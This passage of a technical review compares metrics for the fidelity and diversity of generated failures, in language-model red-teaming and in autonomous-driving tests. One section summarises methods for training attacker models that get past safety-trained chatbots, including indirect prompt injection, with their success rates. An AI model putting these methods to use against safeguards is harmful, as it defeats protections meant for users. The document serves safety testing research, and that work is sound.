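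Fidelity here means that a prompt is fluent and that a user might plausibly write it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* that unnatural prompts are less useful to testers because simple filters can stop them. None of the methods below models how often users would send a given prompt, so fidelity here can't include realistic frequency. There is also no known failure distribution p*(x) to compare a set of attacks against.

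Prompts can be diverse in their wording, their strategy for getting past the target's safety training, or the kind of harm they cause. A hundred paraphrases of one request differ only in wording.

### Three methods from 2024

Attackers trained by reinforcement learning tended to find a few successful prompts and repeat them. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, added two terms to the objective:

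J(q) = Σ q(x) [R(x) + N(x)] − β · D(q‖p₀) + T · H(q)

The last term is an entropy bonus. N(x) is a novelty reward, which is higher when a prompt is less like those the attacker has already written. One part of the reward compares sequences of words, and the other compares meaning, using a network that turns each prompt into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Prompts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together.

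Hong and colleagues also tested larger KL penalties. Raising β made the prompts more varied but less effective, and no value they tried made them both varied and effective. This follows from the formula for the optimum, since a large penalty returns the attacker to the reference model, which writes varied text that rarely causes harm. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased variety of meaning and did not affect variety of wording. The reward for new word sequences increased both.

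The comparison favours the novelty rewards because the two measures of diversity closely match the two rewards. The team also measured diversity over all the prompts written during training, so an attacker that moved from one narrow group of prompts to another could score fairly well even if by the end of training it wrote only one kind.

The method found 196 prompts that led Llama 2, a chat model trained to avoid toxic responses, to give responses that the classifier rated as toxic. Some of these ratings may be mistakes. One published response politely states that college football is not a real activity, which is false but hardly toxic, yet the classifier gave it a 51 percent probability of being toxic.

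In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI first used a language model to prepare thousands of goals, each with a yes-or-no criterion for success. They then trained an attacker to reach whichever goal it was given. In the multi-step version, the attacker makes five attempts at each goal. From the second attempt on, its reward also depends on how much the new prompt differs from the earlier ones.

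One version rewards differences in style rather than topic. It removes the part of each embedding that the goals explain, then compares what is left. Beutel and colleagues also penalised long prompts because an attacker can raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text, and because real people are more likely to come up with short, simple prompts.

They trained each attacker three times against GPT-4 Turbo and tested it on 654 new goals. The diversity scores are based on average distances between embeddings:

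| Method | Successful prompts | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity-driven method | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goals, single-step training | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Goals, multi-step training | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Goals, multi-step training with style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

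Each gain in diversity of style came with a lower success rate, except with the curiosity-driven method, whose success rate varied widely between runs. OpenAI's attackers were still much more varied than ordinary reinforcement learning's, with a modestly lower success rate.

However, the multi-step attacks rarely achieved their assigned goals. Only 3 percent met the goals' own criteria, compared with 15 percent for single-step training. The success reward averaged the goal score and a general harm score, so an attacker could earn half of it by eliciting any harmful response.

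This problem did not arise in a second task, *indirect prompt injection*, in which the attack is in material that the target reads, such as a web page. The goal's criterion was the only measure of success there. The multi-step attacker succeeded in 42 percent of attempts, and its attacks were nearly as diverse as the untrained attacker's (0.20 compared with 0.23).

Lee and colleagues trained the attacker as a generative flow network, which learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. They multiplied a harm term by the prompt's probability under the reference model, with an adjustable weight for each. Since a prompt has only one path, from its first word to its last, the flow condition reduces to

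Z · q(x) = R(x)

If the reference probability has a weight of 1, the target distribution is also the optimum of a KL-penalised objective. The two approaches differ in training, because a flow network can keep learning from stored prompts that it no longer generates.

The flow network worked well against two models without safety training, but its success rate dropped sharply against safety-trained models. Only 11.6 percent of its prompts succeeded against Gemma 2B, a small safety-trained model. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 98.5 percent by writing almost the same prompt every time, and the curiosity-driven method found no successful prompts.

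Balancing harm against fluency was part of the difficulty. Lee and colleagues give three grammatical prompts with nearly equal harm scores but log-probabilities of −26, −83 and −88 under the reference model. With a weight of 1 on the reference probability, a perfect flow network would generate the first prompt more than 10²⁴ times as often as either of the others. The first is also the shortest, and each added word usually makes a text less probable.

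To solve this, they added a second stage of training. They kept every prompt that passed separate thresholds for harm and fluency, then trained a fresh copy of the original language model to imitate these prompts. The success rate against Gemma rose to 85.2 percent, and the prompts remained diverse. But because this stage weighted all the prompts equally, the final attacker no longer samples in proportion to reward.

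The team also tried the attacks on ten other models. The near-identical prompts from reinforcement learning succeeded 91 percent of the time against one of them and never against the other nine. The two-stage attacker succeeded against all ten, at rates from 23 to 77 percent.

### Different wording, same harm

Prompts can be far apart on average in embedding distance even when their generator has collapsed onto a few kinds of harm. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) sorted prompts into the 11 hazard categories of Llama Guard 2, Meta's classifier. Prompts from the curiosity-driven method and the flow network were fairly far apart by embedding distance, but they concentrated on a few categories. In the published examples, each of these two methods kept to a single kind of harm and rephrased similar requests.

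Active Attacks addresses this by repairing the target during the search:

1. Train the attacker and collect the prompts that succeed.
2. Train the target to refuse those prompts.
3. Reset the attacker to its original state and clear its stored prompts.
4. Repeat for about five rounds, keeping a separate collection of all successful prompts.
5. Train a final attacker to imitate the whole collection.

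Each repair removes the reward for the weakness the attacker has just exploited, whereas a car under test usually stays the same throughout the search. The attacker can move from one kind of harm to another without losing the first, because the collection keeps both.

The new method found prompts in 6 of the 11 categories, but this count depends on the classifier. The published example for one category, specialised advice, is an ordinary medical question with an answer that appears correct. The repairs added 78 minutes to about 22.5 hours of training, or 6 percent.

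The added variety modestly lowered the attack success rate. Across four unrepaired target models, 88.8 percent of the final attacker's prompts succeeded, compared with 96.6 percent for the flow network without repairs.

Yun and colleagues also report a gain of more than 400 times in "cross-attack success rates", from 0.07 to 31.28 percent. Each attacker was tested against a target trained to refuse the other's prompts, so this is not a before-and-after comparison. The new attacker succeeded 31.28 percent of the time, and the flow network succeeded 0.07 percent of the time. Averaged over all four target models, the rates were 28 and 0.24 percent. These results are still good evidence that the new attacker's prompts cover most of what the flow network's prompts do, and more.

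### Why flow networks collapsed in practice

An attacker trained as a flow network can satisfy its training condition on every prompt it writes while missing most of the rewarded prompts it is meant to cover. Suppose 100 prompts each earn a reward of 1 and all others earn almost nothing. A perfect flow network writes each of the 100 with a probability of 1 percent, and Z is 100. An attacker that writes only two of them, each half the time, also satisfies Z · q(x) = R(x) for everything it writes, with Z equal to 2. It receives no error signal until one of the other 98 prompts is added to training from another source, such as a set of stored prompts.

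*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) identifies three further problems. Z is hard to estimate because it is a sum over all possible texts. The harm score is noisy because the same prompt can lead to different responses. Classifiers give moderate harm scores to meaningless text, so an attacker can get stuck writing gibberish.

They remove Z by comparing prompts in pairs and minimising

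[log (q(x₁)/q(x₂)) − log (R(x₁)/R(x₂))]²

They also skip pairs whose rewards are so close that the difference may be noise. The pairwise formula removes an unstable estimate, but it still cannot detect missing prompts. In the example above, the attacker that writes two prompts has a pairwise error of zero.

The third change makes fluency a minimum requirement. They average the log-probabilities of the prompt's seven least likely *tokens* (words or parts of words), and the prompt earns no reward if this average is below a set limit. Above the limit, fluency has no further effect. This replaces multiplying the reward by the reference probability of the whole prompt.

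To measure diversity, the team generated 1,024 prompts and counted groups of similar successful ones, which they call unique attacks. They tested each fluency rule with the original training formula and with the pairwise one:

| Fluency rule | Unique attacks, formula with Z | Unique attacks, pairwise formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply by reference probability | 14 | 20 |
| Minimum log-probability for the whole prompt | 65 | 78 |
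| Minimum for the seven least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

Without a fluency rule, neither attacker found a successful prompt, so they needed some fidelity to find any failures. The choice of fluency rule mattered more than the choice of formula. With the original formula, replacing the reference probability with a simple minimum raised the count from 14 to 65.

A fluency limit only has to exclude nonsense, so it is more like a limit on physical acceleration than the limits on road users' behaviour that can exclude real failures. Multiplying by the reference probability also makes the attacker favour the fluent prompts to which the reference model assigns higher probability.

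The complete method produced far more variety than the earlier flow network with almost the same success rate. These are averages of three runs against a small Qwen model:

| Method | Successful prompts | Unique attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.7% | 3 |
| Curiosity-driven method | 36.8% | 4 |
| Rainbow Teaming (quality-diversity archive) | 66.1% | 33 |
| Earlier flow network | 93.8% | 18 |
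| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

The earlier flow network therefore had room to improve, since better training added variety with almost no drop in success. The earlier network's 1,024 prompts used only about 78 different words, compared with about 1,500 for the new method.

The sevenfold increase in unique attacks partly depends on how the team grouped the prompts. With another grouping method, the counts in one comparison were 18 and 81. The number of harm categories rose only from 4 to 7, and violent crime remained the most common. The pairwise formula is not essential either, since Kwon and colleagues found about as many unique attacks when they replaced Z with a simple average or median over each batch.

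### Following the loss of diversity during training

*Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that attackers trained with GRPO settled on a narrow set of framings. Besides the entropy bonus discussed earlier, the researchers tried a method for stabilizing the randomness of word choice. It kept the randomness stable but didn't change the attacker's main strategy.

They also trained the target to resist the attacks. In the better of their two versions, the share of harmful responses fell from 23.7 to 1.7 percent on one standard test, but only from 39.3 to 24.0 percent on a collection of attacks in a different style. They suggest the narrow range of training attacks may explain the difference.

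Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tried to reproduce the collapse and measured diversity after every attacker update. The experiment had three runs with an attacker based on Qwen2.5-14B and a smaller target, Phi-4-mini. The attacker received a reward of 1 for a successful prompt and 0 otherwise. Diversity was not rewarded, and the KL penalty was small (a weight of 0.005). Each round had two attacker updates, then one update that trained the target to refuse successful attacks.

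After each attacker update, the attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 26 harmful behaviours that were not used in training. Tava calculated the average embedding distance d between the prompts for each behaviour and compared it with the untrained attacker's:

attack diversity retention = Σ d(trained) / Σ d(untrained)

The sums run over the behaviours, and a value of 0.75 means that a quarter of the original spread is gone. Tava measured success against the original target, so the target's later training did not affect the success figures below:

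| Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retention after the first one or two updates | 1.41 | 1.66 | 1.01 |
| Diversity retention after 24 updates | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| The same, comparing prompts of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Behaviours for which the first prompt succeeded, before and after | 4% → 85% | 0% → 58% | 0% → 77% |
| Most common strategy's share of successful training attacks at the end | 79% | 63% | 32% |

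In two of the runs, the prompts became more varied at first, so a team that checked diversity only after two updates would have concluded that training increased it.

Part of the later decline arises because the prompts grew longer in all three runs, and longer prompts tend to have embeddings that lie closer together. Estimates that correct for length show a smaller decline and are less certain.

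Runs 1 and 3 retained the same embedding spread but used very different mixes of strategies. In run 1, one strategy accounted for 79 percent of successful attacks, while in run 3 no strategy accounted for more than 32 percent. The exact shares are uncertain because an automatic system assigned the strategy labels, but embedding spread alone would not have shown the difference.

The experiment has several limits. Both models are small by current standards, and every attack was a single prompt rather than a conversation. Results after rounds 4 and 8 did not meet the threshold for reduced diversity, and Tava decided when to stop after seeing later results that did, which can make the findings look more certain than they are. The experiment also had no comparison group, such as an attacker trained against an unchanging target, so it cannot isolate the cause of the decline in diversity.

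Small differences in reward can concentrate the optimum of a KL-penalised objective, but they are unlikely to have caused the collapse here. The target's responses were deterministic, so at any given stage a prompt either succeeded or failed, and all successful prompts earned the same reward. Drift during training and the reference model's preferences remain plausible causes.

The second possibility is that some of the decline is a normal result of learning. Nearly all of the untrained attacker's prompts failed. If successful prompts are more alike than unsuccessful ones, even an attacker that sampled all the successful prompts in proportion would have a retention below 1. Comparing only successful prompts would settle this, but the untrained attackers produced just 20 across the three runs.

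### What these results add to those from driving

Language-model testers can use hazard categories as a rough list of failure modes, which driving researchers usually lack. With such a list, Yun and colleagues could see that prompts that looked varied by one measure differed mostly in how the attacker phrased the same kind of request. The street-crossing archive illustrated this problem only hypothetically, with nine cells containing different collisions that had the same cause.

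Conversely, Beutel and colleagues saw prompts that were meant to elicit different harms but followed the same template. These would fall into several harm categories, although one weakness in the target's safety training might explain them all. A harm category describes the outcome, like the side on which a car is hit, and does not identify the fault that caused it.

Testers have to check the variety of generated failures directly, even if a perfectly trained generator would cover every failure mode. Diffusion-based failure sampling came close to the true failure distribution in simulators where researchers had found only one or two failure modes. Language models can fail in far more ways, and a flow network with a suitable target distribution still produced only 18 groups of attacks in 1,024 prompts.

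Repairing the system during the search could also work for driving, but a failure found after several repairs is a failure of the modified software. Engineers would have to rerun each failure scenario on the original software, as Yun and colleagues did when they tested their final attacker's prompts on the original language models.

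## How are fidelity and diversity measured?

The choice of measure can decide which generator looks best. On the simulated lunar lander, for example, adaptive stress testing scored better on failure rate, but diffusion-based failure sampling scored better on coverage. The coverage score comes from research on image generators, where it compares generated pictures with real ones. In safety testing, it compares generated failures with *reference failures*, which are true samples from the failure distribution p*(x). Most driving studies have no reference failures, so they use other measures, which usually differ between studies.

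### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, describe four scores based on nearest neighbours. Precision and recall come from earlier work, and density and coverage are their proposed replacements. All four treat each failure as a point in space, with similar failures close together. Each point has a sphere around it that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same set. For N reference failures xᵢ and M generated failures yⱼ, the scores are:

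- precision = (1/M) Σⱼ 1[yⱼ lies in the sphere of at least one xᵢ]
- recall = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[xᵢ lies in the sphere of at least one yⱼ]
- density = (1/kM) Σⱼ Σᵢ 1[yⱼ lies in the sphere of xᵢ]
- coverage = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[the sphere of xᵢ contains at least one yⱼ]

Precision and density measure fidelity, while recall and coverage measure diversity.

Suppose random simulation of the street crossing has produced five reference failures, and the testers describe each one only by the speed of impact. In three van failures, the car brakes late and hits the girl at 20, 22 and 24 km/h. In two low-sun failures, it hardly brakes and hits the pedestrian at 46 and 48 km/h. The generator has collapsed onto the low-sun failures and produces impacts at 46.6, 46.8, 47.2 and 47.4 km/h. With k = 1, every reference sphere has a radius of 2 km/h:

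| Reference failure | Sphere | Generated failures inside |
|---|---|---|
| Van, 20 km/h | 18 to 22 | 0 |
| Van, 22 km/h | 20 to 24 | 0 |
| Van, 24 km/h | 22 to 26 | 0 |
| Low sun, 46 km/h | 44 to 48 | 4 |
| Low sun, 48 km/h | 46 to 50 | 4 |

Each generated failure lies in two reference spheres, so the density is 8/(1 × 4) = 2.0 and the precision is 1. Only two of the five spheres contain a generated failure, so the coverage is 0.4.

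A generator that sampled p*(x) perfectly would have an average density of 1. This generator's density is 2.0 because its failures are concentrated where reference spheres overlap, not because they are twice as realistic. A collapsed generator can easily reach a high density in this way.

Recall is zero in this example because the generated failures lie so close together that their spheres, with a radius of 0.2 km/h, miss even the low-sun reference failures. If the generator also produces one bump at 5 km/h, the nearest generated failure is 41.6 km/h away, so the new sphere extends up to 46.6 km/h and contains four of the five reference failures. Recall rises to 0.8, although the generator still produces no van failures. Coverage stays at 0.4 because its spheres are centered on the reference failures, so the added bump doesn't enlarge them. Naeem and colleagues expect reference data to include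 fewer outliers than generated data.

### How many reference failures does coverage need?

Coverage can also mislead when there are few reference failures. Naeem and colleagues prove that a perfect generator has an expected coverage of

1 − [(N − 1) ⋯ (N − k)] / [(M + N − 1) ⋯ (M + N − k)]

With five reference failures, four generated ones and k = 1, a perfect generator's expected coverage is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. A generator that produces only van failures, at 21, 22.5, 23 and 24.5 km/h, has a higher coverage of 0.6. The expected value also depends on the number of generated failures. With 40 instead of four, a perfect generator would average 0.91.

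With k = 2, the van-only generator scores 1.0. Each low-sun failure has only one low-sun neighbour, so its sphere now extends to the nearest van failure, at 24 km/h. The generated van failure at 24.5 km/h falls inside both spheres, so both low-sun failures count as covered.

To prevent this, every failure mode needs more than k members in the reference set. Naeem and colleagues recommend k = 5 with 10,000 reference samples and 10,000 generated samples. A perfect generator scores about 0.97 with these settings. With k = 5, a mode that makes up 1 percent of failures needs a reference set of at least 600 failures to have six members on average. At the speed of the lander simulations by Delecki and colleagues, collecting 10,000 true failures would take almost 13 years of processor time.

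### How the measures did in sanity checks

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested these four measures and eight related ones on artificial data where they knew how a good measure should respond. In some tests, they moved one bell curve away from another or added an outlier. In others, they removed nine of ten modes, either one at a time or by shrinking all nine together. They also varied the amount of data, the shape of the distributions and the number of dimensions.

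The 15 tests have 30 pass-or-fail criteria. Some criteria require only that a score behaves sensibly, and others require it to come close to 0 or 1 in extreme cases. Counting the passes gives the following totals:

| Pair of measures | Fidelity measure | Diversity measure |
|---|---|---|
| Improved precision and recall | 11 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Density and coverage | 18 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Integrated α-precision and β-recall | 11 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
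| Precision cover and recall cover | 10 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Symmetric precision and recall | 10 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Probabilistic precision and recall | 13 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

"Improved" precision and recall are the versions defined above.

The totals are a poor guide for a safety tester choosing a measure, because some criteria are more relevant than others. Removing modes is the situation closest to a collapsed stress test, and coverage is the only diversity measure that passes all four criteria for it. Improved recall fails when the nine modes shrink together.

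The most serious problem for small sets of rare failures is that scores depend on sample size. All 12 measures failed a test of whether the score is stable once both sets contain 1,000 points, and many were still changing at around 10,000. A coverage score based on 100 reference failures is therefore not comparable with one based on 1,000.

Räisä and colleagues also conclude that no current measure can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms. The lander scores are therefore good evidence that diffusion-based failure sampling covers more than stress testing does, but weaker evidence of how much it misses.

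The measures also have trouble detecting a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions are identical, and all 12 failed the main criterion for this. For example, each of the F-16 scenarios described earlier has 1,200 sensor errors. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, two random scenarios lie about 49.0 apart. Shifting one error by five standard deviations increases the distance only to about 49.2, so a nearest-neighbour score will barely change even if that error causes the crash.

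Räisä and colleagues respond to the objection that artificial data are too simple to represent real applications. They argue that simple data let researchers isolate one problem at a time, and that a measure which fails on easy cases is unlikely to work on hard ones. They also accept that some of the checks may be irrelevant or flawed, but point out that every measure fails so many checks that removing a few would not make it adequate.

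The third objection is that a measure can be useful without being perfect. They agree, but say that users still need to know which weaknesses affect their own data. The objection is partly valid in stress testing. A gap as large as the one on the lander is unlikely to be an artefact of sample size, since both methods were measured against the same reference set, though a difference of a few hundredths between two good samplers could well be one.

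### Measures used for driving scenarios

Driving researchers rarely have enough true failures for a coverage score. Most of their measures need only the generated scenarios, sometimes with recordings of ordinary traffic:

| Measure | What raises the score | How the score can rise without better tests | Are reference failures necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between trajectories | Paths that lie far apart | Different movements long before the same crash | No |
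| Number of clusters or failure types | Failures in many categories | More runs or narrower categories | Only to calculate a share of all true types |
| Entropy over severity or contact classes | Equal numbers in each class | One kind of crash at several speeds | No |
| Dispersion over the input space | Tests spread across all possible inputs | Harmless runs in empty areas | No |
| Likelihood under a traffic model | Behaviour that the model rates as common | Shorter scenarios, or one common movement repeated | No, but the model needs recorded traffic |
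| Limits on acceleration and jerk | Smooth movement | Many calm bystanders around one violent attacker | No |

*Distances between trajectories* usually give every moment the same weight. Suppose two 15-second drives are 5 metres apart for 12 seconds, then match for the last 3 and end in the same collision. Their average distance is 4 metres. Two other drives are identical for 14 seconds, but in the last second the pedestrian hits opposite sides of the bonnet, 1.5 metres apart. Their average distance is only 0.1 metres, although their collisions differ more.

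Averaging distance over all pairs in a suite also favours extremes. If 100 collisions are evenly spaced along 10 metres of road, the average distance between two of them is about 3.4 metres. If half happen at one end and half at the other, the average is about 5 metres, so the second suite scores higher even though its collisions happen at only two points.

*Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* (Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) compares scenarios at the moment of greatest danger, so that irrelevant early movements don't affect the comparison. It uses angles to describe the vehicles' positions at that moment. Its genetic algorithm preserves several groups of similar scenarios, called species. One version groups scenarios by their starting parameters, and the other by their angles. According to the paper, the parameter version can return scenarios that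 start very differently but look alike when the danger peaks. Grouping by angles removes that redundancy but, like the descriptors of an archive, can miss differences in cause.

*Counts of failure types* are easier to understand, but they depend on how researchers define the types and which total they use. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) starts from US reports of crashes involving automated vehicles. It defines 25 possible types by the road, the movements of the two vehicles and the presence of a work zone. Only 14 types occurred in the 235 crashes it used, and one type accounted for 104 of them.

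They sorted the crashes into 20 clusters and generated one test scenario for each. The clusters included 11 crash types, which is 79 percent of the types in the records but 44 percent of all possible types. A test suite containing only the most common type would cover 7 percent of the recorded types and 44 percent of the recorded crashes. Parashar and Fan list the lack of a unified definition of coverage as a limitation of their work.

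Neither percentage describes how the tested driving program fails. Only four of the 20 scenarios caused a collision on the first run. All four contained a work zone, one of them by mistake, and Parashar and Fan report that the program often hit the cones. The four collisions may therefore have exposed the same weakness, although Parashar and Fan also mention side collisions at a roundabout. Real crash records help make scenarios realistic, but they describe failures of other systems, so they are not reference failures for the program under test.

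*Entropy over classes* is highest when each class contains the same number of failures, even if there are few failures in total. *CCFM* scores the entropy of contact regions from 0 to 1. In its main comparison, the generator with the highest score, 0.97, caused collisions in only 4.0 percent of scenes, while the *CCFM* generator scored 0.89 and caused collisions in 46.4 percent.

Restricting the *CCFM* generator to rear-end collisions increased its entropy to 0.96, but almost 30 percent of the resulting events were not rear-end collisions. A generator can therefore gain entropy by producing events that were not requested. Entropy over severity classes can also mislead, because a generator can fill the classes "minor", "serious" and "fatal" by varying the speed of one kind of crash.

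*Dispersion* measures how well the tests fill the space of possible inputs. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, place a grid of n points over that space, spaced δ apart, and calculate

C = 1 − (1/n) · Σ min(dⱼ, δ) / δ

where dⱼ is the distance from grid point j to the nearest test. A grid point with a test exactly on it adds 1/n to the score, and one with no test within δ adds nothing.

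They applied it to an artificial problem with two inputs and two separate failure regions. A statistical model predicted where the failures were, and different rules used its predictions to choose the next test. Each rule, and a combination of all three, had 90 simulations in each of five runs with different random seeds:

| Rule for choosing tests | Dispersion score | Tests that fail | Error in estimated failure probability |
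|---|---|---|---|
| Explore uncertain areas | 0.233 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Refine the edges of failure regions | 0.056 | 41.1% | 93.7% |
| Sample predicted failures | 0.066 | 70.7% | 21.7% |
| All three rules | 0.138 | 29.8% | 3.6% |

Exploration averaged about four failures per run but had the best dispersion score, because the formula counts harmless tests as much as failures. Dispersion is useful for checking whether a search has neglected part of a small input space, but computing it on a grid quickly becomes impossible in larger spaces. For the F-16's 1,200 sensor errors, ten grid points per dimension would mean 10¹²⁰⁰ points.

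*Likelihood* measures fidelity by the probability of each scenario under a traffic model or another nominal distribution. A sum of log-probabilities tends to favour short scenarios, as it does short prompts for language models. An average over scenarios can hide a few absurd failures among many ordinary ones.

Moss and colleagues plot the log-probabilities of all the failures they find. They tested a neural network that detects runways for landing aircraft, varying the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, and the network failed in 571 of 999 simulations. The plot peaked towards the more probable end, which means many of the failures involved fairly normal approaches. This kind of plot doesn't measure diversity, because one common failure repeated 571 times would also produce a peak at the probable end.

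*Limits on acceleration and jerk* (the rate at which acceleration changes) help check whether generated movement is physically realistic. Researchers either count violations of a fixed limit or compare the generated values with those in recorded traffic. *CCFM* compares the values using the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much of one histogram has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other.

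A car can move smoothly and satisfy every limit but still behave implausibly, for example by drifting into oncoming traffic for no reason. Conversely, comparison with ordinary driving can penalise a realistic emergency stop.

Averages over all vehicles in a scene can also hide the attacker's lower fidelity. In the *CCFM* scenarios, the average distance from the recorded paths was 5.9 metres for all vehicles but 12.0 metres for the attacker. The off-road rate was 5.4 percent for the vehicles that only reacted to traffic and 10.0 percent for the attacker. Testers should report the attacker's movements separately.

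### How little the studies agree

Song and colleagues found more than 160 measures in the 91 studies they surveyed. Of the 20 measures they list for diversity, 16 appear in only one study each and 4 appear in two. Two papers that both claim greater diversity are therefore unlikely to have measured the same thing.

Studies agree somewhat more on how to measure realism than diversity, and they measure realism more often. Twelve studies use the minimum final displacement error, which is the distance from the end point of the recorded path to the nearest end point among the generated paths. Like RiskFlow's realism score, this measure penalises sensible choices that differ from the recording.

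The same quantity can count as good in one study and bad in another. The average displacement between two trajectories measures error if one is a recording, but diversity if both are generated. A low collision rate can indicate realism, because crashes are rare in ordinary traffic, while a high one can indicate that the tests are effective. Both uses are reasonable, but a reader has to know whether the researchers were trying to produce collisions.

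"Coverage" can refer to reference failures that have generated scenarios near them, filled cells in an archive, or the spread of tests over a grid. In *Learning from Risk* (2025), the "long-tail coverage rate" is the proportion of scenarios that pass three thresholds for rare events, so a generator that kept repeating one passing scenario would score 100 percent.

### Why one combined score hides the trade-off

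Researchers often combine fidelity, danger and diversity into one number to rank generators. The weights set how much fidelity a gain in diversity is worth, and readers can't recover the separate scores from the combined one. A generator with a fidelity of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.3 has the same average as one that scores 0.6 on both. An engineer who needs believable examples might prefer the first, while one searching for unknown weaknesses might prefer the second.

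Results from Moss and colleagues show that a combined score can favour the wrong method. Averaging the dispersion score and the failure rate gives 0.39 for sampling predicted failures, 0.22 for the combination of rules and 0.14 for exploration. But when sampling predicted failures, the estimate of the failure probability was off by 21.7 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for the combination and 4.4 percent for exploration. Multiplying the two scores gives the same misleading order.

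Combined scores can also change when the generator does not. *CCFM* scales its composite scores to the other entries in each table. The complete *CCFM* generator has the same collision rate, off-road rate and distance from recorded movements in four of the comparisons, but its realism scores are 0.72, 1.00, 0.96 and 0.71 because the other entries differ. Readers can use these scores to rank entries within a table, but not to track progress from one paper to the next.

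The same problem can arise in a score for a single property. The realism score in *Learning from Risk* adds up five quantities, including likelihood, smoothness and the spread of the model's internal variables. Smoother driving could therefore hide a fall in likelihood. The spread is also closer to diversity than to realism.

### How to report the trade-off

A plot with fidelity on one axis and diversity on the other shows both properties together. Most generators have a setting that trades one for the other, such as a temperature or a penalty weight, so each generator should appear as a curve over several values of that setting. If one curve lies above another throughout, that generator is better on both measures. If they cross, the choice depends on how much fidelity the test requires.

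The comparison should use an *equal simulation budget* that includes the runs spent on training. Otherwise a generator can look more diverse just because it had more chances to find failures. At the street crossing, for example, a perfect sampler finds an average of 2.2 of the three failure modes in five failures and 2.9 in 20. It therefore helps to report both the number of failure modes found with the whole budget and the number found in equally large random samples of each generator's failures. The first count shows how many modes testers find with the budget they have, and the second shows how varied the generator's output is.

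Diversity should be measured only over valid failures, which break the safety requirement and stay within the stated limits on realism. If the aim is to find faults in the tested system, a competent driver should also have avoided them. In Parashar and Fan's study, the 20 clusters included 11 crash types, but the four first-run collisions belonged to only two types as the simulator built them. The number of valid failures should appear next to the diversity score, because an entropy of 0.97 means little when it comes from a handful of collisions.

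Results also need *intervals over random seeds*, computed across repeated training runs and not just across scenarios from one trained generator. With five runs, a standard 95 percent interval extends about 1.24 standard deviations on either side of the mean. The cross-entropy method on the F-16 had a mean coverage of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.36, so its interval would run from −0.11 to 0.79. Coverage cannot be negative, so when runs are this few and uneven, it is better to plot each one. The interval for diffusion-based failure sampling is only 0.975 to 0.987, so its advantage is clear despite the small number of runs.

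Testers should state the *feature space*: the numbers that describe each failure, their units or scaling, the distance formula, and the value of k or the clustering threshold. Expressing speed in metres per second instead of km/h divides its differences by 3.6, which can change the nearest neighbours if the other features keep their units. If the features are learned, the scores also depend on the network that produces them. Naeem and colleagues found that a network trained on ordinary photographs gave less sensible scores for handwritten digits and sound recordings than a network with random weights. For driving, a sensible check is to calculate diversity once from the starting parameters and once from the moment of impact. If only the first score is high, the generator has probably found many ways to set up the same crash.

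## When do generated failures count as evidence about the system?

Measures of fidelity and diversity describe a set of failures, but engineers usually want to know about the car itself. A crash reveals a fault only if better driving would have prevented it, and it helps testers estimate risk only if they know how often such scenarios occur. Some crashes add to the accident rate but reveal no fault, such as when a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of the car. A crash caused by another driver's bizarre swerve may reveal a fault, but one that hardly ever matters.

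### The reference driver in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 sets requirements for automated lane keeping on motorways. Its third annex divides dangerous situations into preventable and unpreventable ones, according to how a simulated "competent and careful human driver" performs in them. The annex covers three situations: another vehicle cuts in, brakes suddenly, or leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stopped vehicle.

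It gives two models of this driver, both able to brake but not steer. The first takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches full braking of about 7.6 metres per second squared in 0.6 seconds. The second, called the *fuzzy safety model*, also has a reaction time of 0.75 seconds but matches its braking to the danger. It slows gently when the gap becomes uncomfortable and brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared when a collision is imminent.

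With these figures, the first driver needs about 33 metres to stop from 50 km/h and the second about 30. If a lorry changes lane and reveals a stopped car 31 metres ahead, the first driver hits the car and the second stops just short of it, so whether the crash counts as preventable depends on which driver model is used.

Testers can apply either model to a generated crash with a *replay test*:

1. Record the crash, including the adversary's path and speed.
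2. Repeat the scenario with the same adversary motion, but let the reference driver control the tested car.
3. If the reference driver avoids the collision, attribute the original crash to the tested system.

The 2019 reward for improper driving depended on whether the car had broken formal rules. The feasibility limits in SaFeR and ScenePilot require only that some manoeuvre could have avoided the crash. The replay test uses a more specific standard, the response of one particular driver.

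Keeping the adversary's motion fixed makes the comparison fair, but it can make a crash look easier to avoid than it was. When the reference driver brakes early, the adversary does not react. In a live simulation, an adversary trained to cause collisions could have adjusted its path and hit the reference driver too.

### How CARS produces attributable crashes

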